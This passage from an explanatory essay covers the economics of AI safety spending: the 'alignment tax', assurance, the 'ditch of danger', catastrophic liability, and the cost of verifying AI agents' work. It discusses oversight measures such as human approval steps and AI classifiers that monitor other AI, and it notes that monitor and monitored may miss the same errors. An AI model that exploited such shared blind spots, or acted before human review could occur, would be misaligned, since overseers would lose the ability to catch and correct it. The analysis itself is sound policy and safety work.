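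The case for starting early holds up better within the model, but it depends on the assumption that danger ends when development does. A 51% risk would still be terrible. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to about 14%. Gan also doesn't model competition between companies directly, and instead represents rivals by a 12-month limit on delay. The company has no interests of its own, and the regulator can see and enforce how it uses its computing. The results therefore concern what a regulator should ask for, and don't show that a company would do it voluntarily.

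### Why spending doesn't show that a system is safe

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other researchers, Krueger (2023) objected to the term "alignment tax" because it "assumes that you can pay the tax and then your system is aligned". Unlike a taxpayer, who can settle a bill by paying a fixed amount, a developer can spend any amount on safety and still have an unsafe system.

Defining the tax as an extra cost avoids the mistake in principle, but people easily confuse the two meanings. The $618,000 in the worked example belongs on the right side of the decision rule and isn't evidence for any figure on the left. The company has to measure the harm avoided separately, which is very hard for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 per task, it would need about 30,000 independent, realistic trials without an accident.

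Krueger points out that many of the real trade-offs concern assurance, meaning how well anyone knows that a system is safe. His main example is keeping a person in charge. An organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do, while an AI could act on it within milliseconds. As AI gets faster, waiting for people becomes a greater disadvantage, so an alignment tax that looks acceptable today may not stay that way.

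He also describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to deploy long before it becomes trustworthy, so partial safety work can increase total harm. For example, if the approval step halves accidents per thousand commands, but subscribers respond by giving the assistant three times as many commands, total accidents rise by 50%. The company should therefore count accidents per year as well as per command.

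For the largest risks, a developer bears almost none of the expected harm. Krueger imagines earning a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is about 8,000 lives. Even a developer that accepted full liability couldn't pay for such a disaster. Neither users' trust nor the threat of lawsuits can therefore make it weigh the risk properly, which leaves rules that apply before release.

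### Safe designs that pay for themselves

Some safety work needs no such rules because it saves money, as writing new Android code in Rust probably did for Google. Developers of safety methods can aim for this. Tice and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to adopt a method that is simple to add and barely reduces capability. Their own method adds documents to the training text and needs no new algorithm, but it lowered scores on general tests by a few points.

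Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more broadly in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check it. Companies that can verify what their agents did, and accept liability for it, will have something to sell that rivals can't easily copy. On this view, checking is part of production and may become a company's best protection against competitors.

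The same economists explain why companies may skip checking anyway. As checking becomes more expensive relative to producing, companies can profit by releasing unchecked work and leaving others to bear the hidden faults. The economists also warn against using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors. The classifier that caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did is a counterexample for one narrow task, but it doesn't show that the checking AI and the AI it checks fail independently on harder tasks. The economists' paper is theoretical, and its two predictions differ on whether buyers can tell checked work from unchecked work. If buyers can't, a company that skips the checks has lower costs and its work looks just as good to them.

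Claims that a disputed feature will pay for itself also warrant some scepticism. Companies tend to adopt profitable features without much argument, so the ones still under debate are more likely to have a net cost. But a company may overlook a profitable feature if the savings arrive years after the spending, if they go to a different department, or if nobody has measured them. Such a claim is more convincing if it includes one of these reasons.

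The coding assistant's most promising buyers are businesses that ask for accident records before signing a contract. If the approval step gave the company a record good enough to win 13 of these businesses, with 200 subscriptions each, their fees would cover the step's first-year cost.
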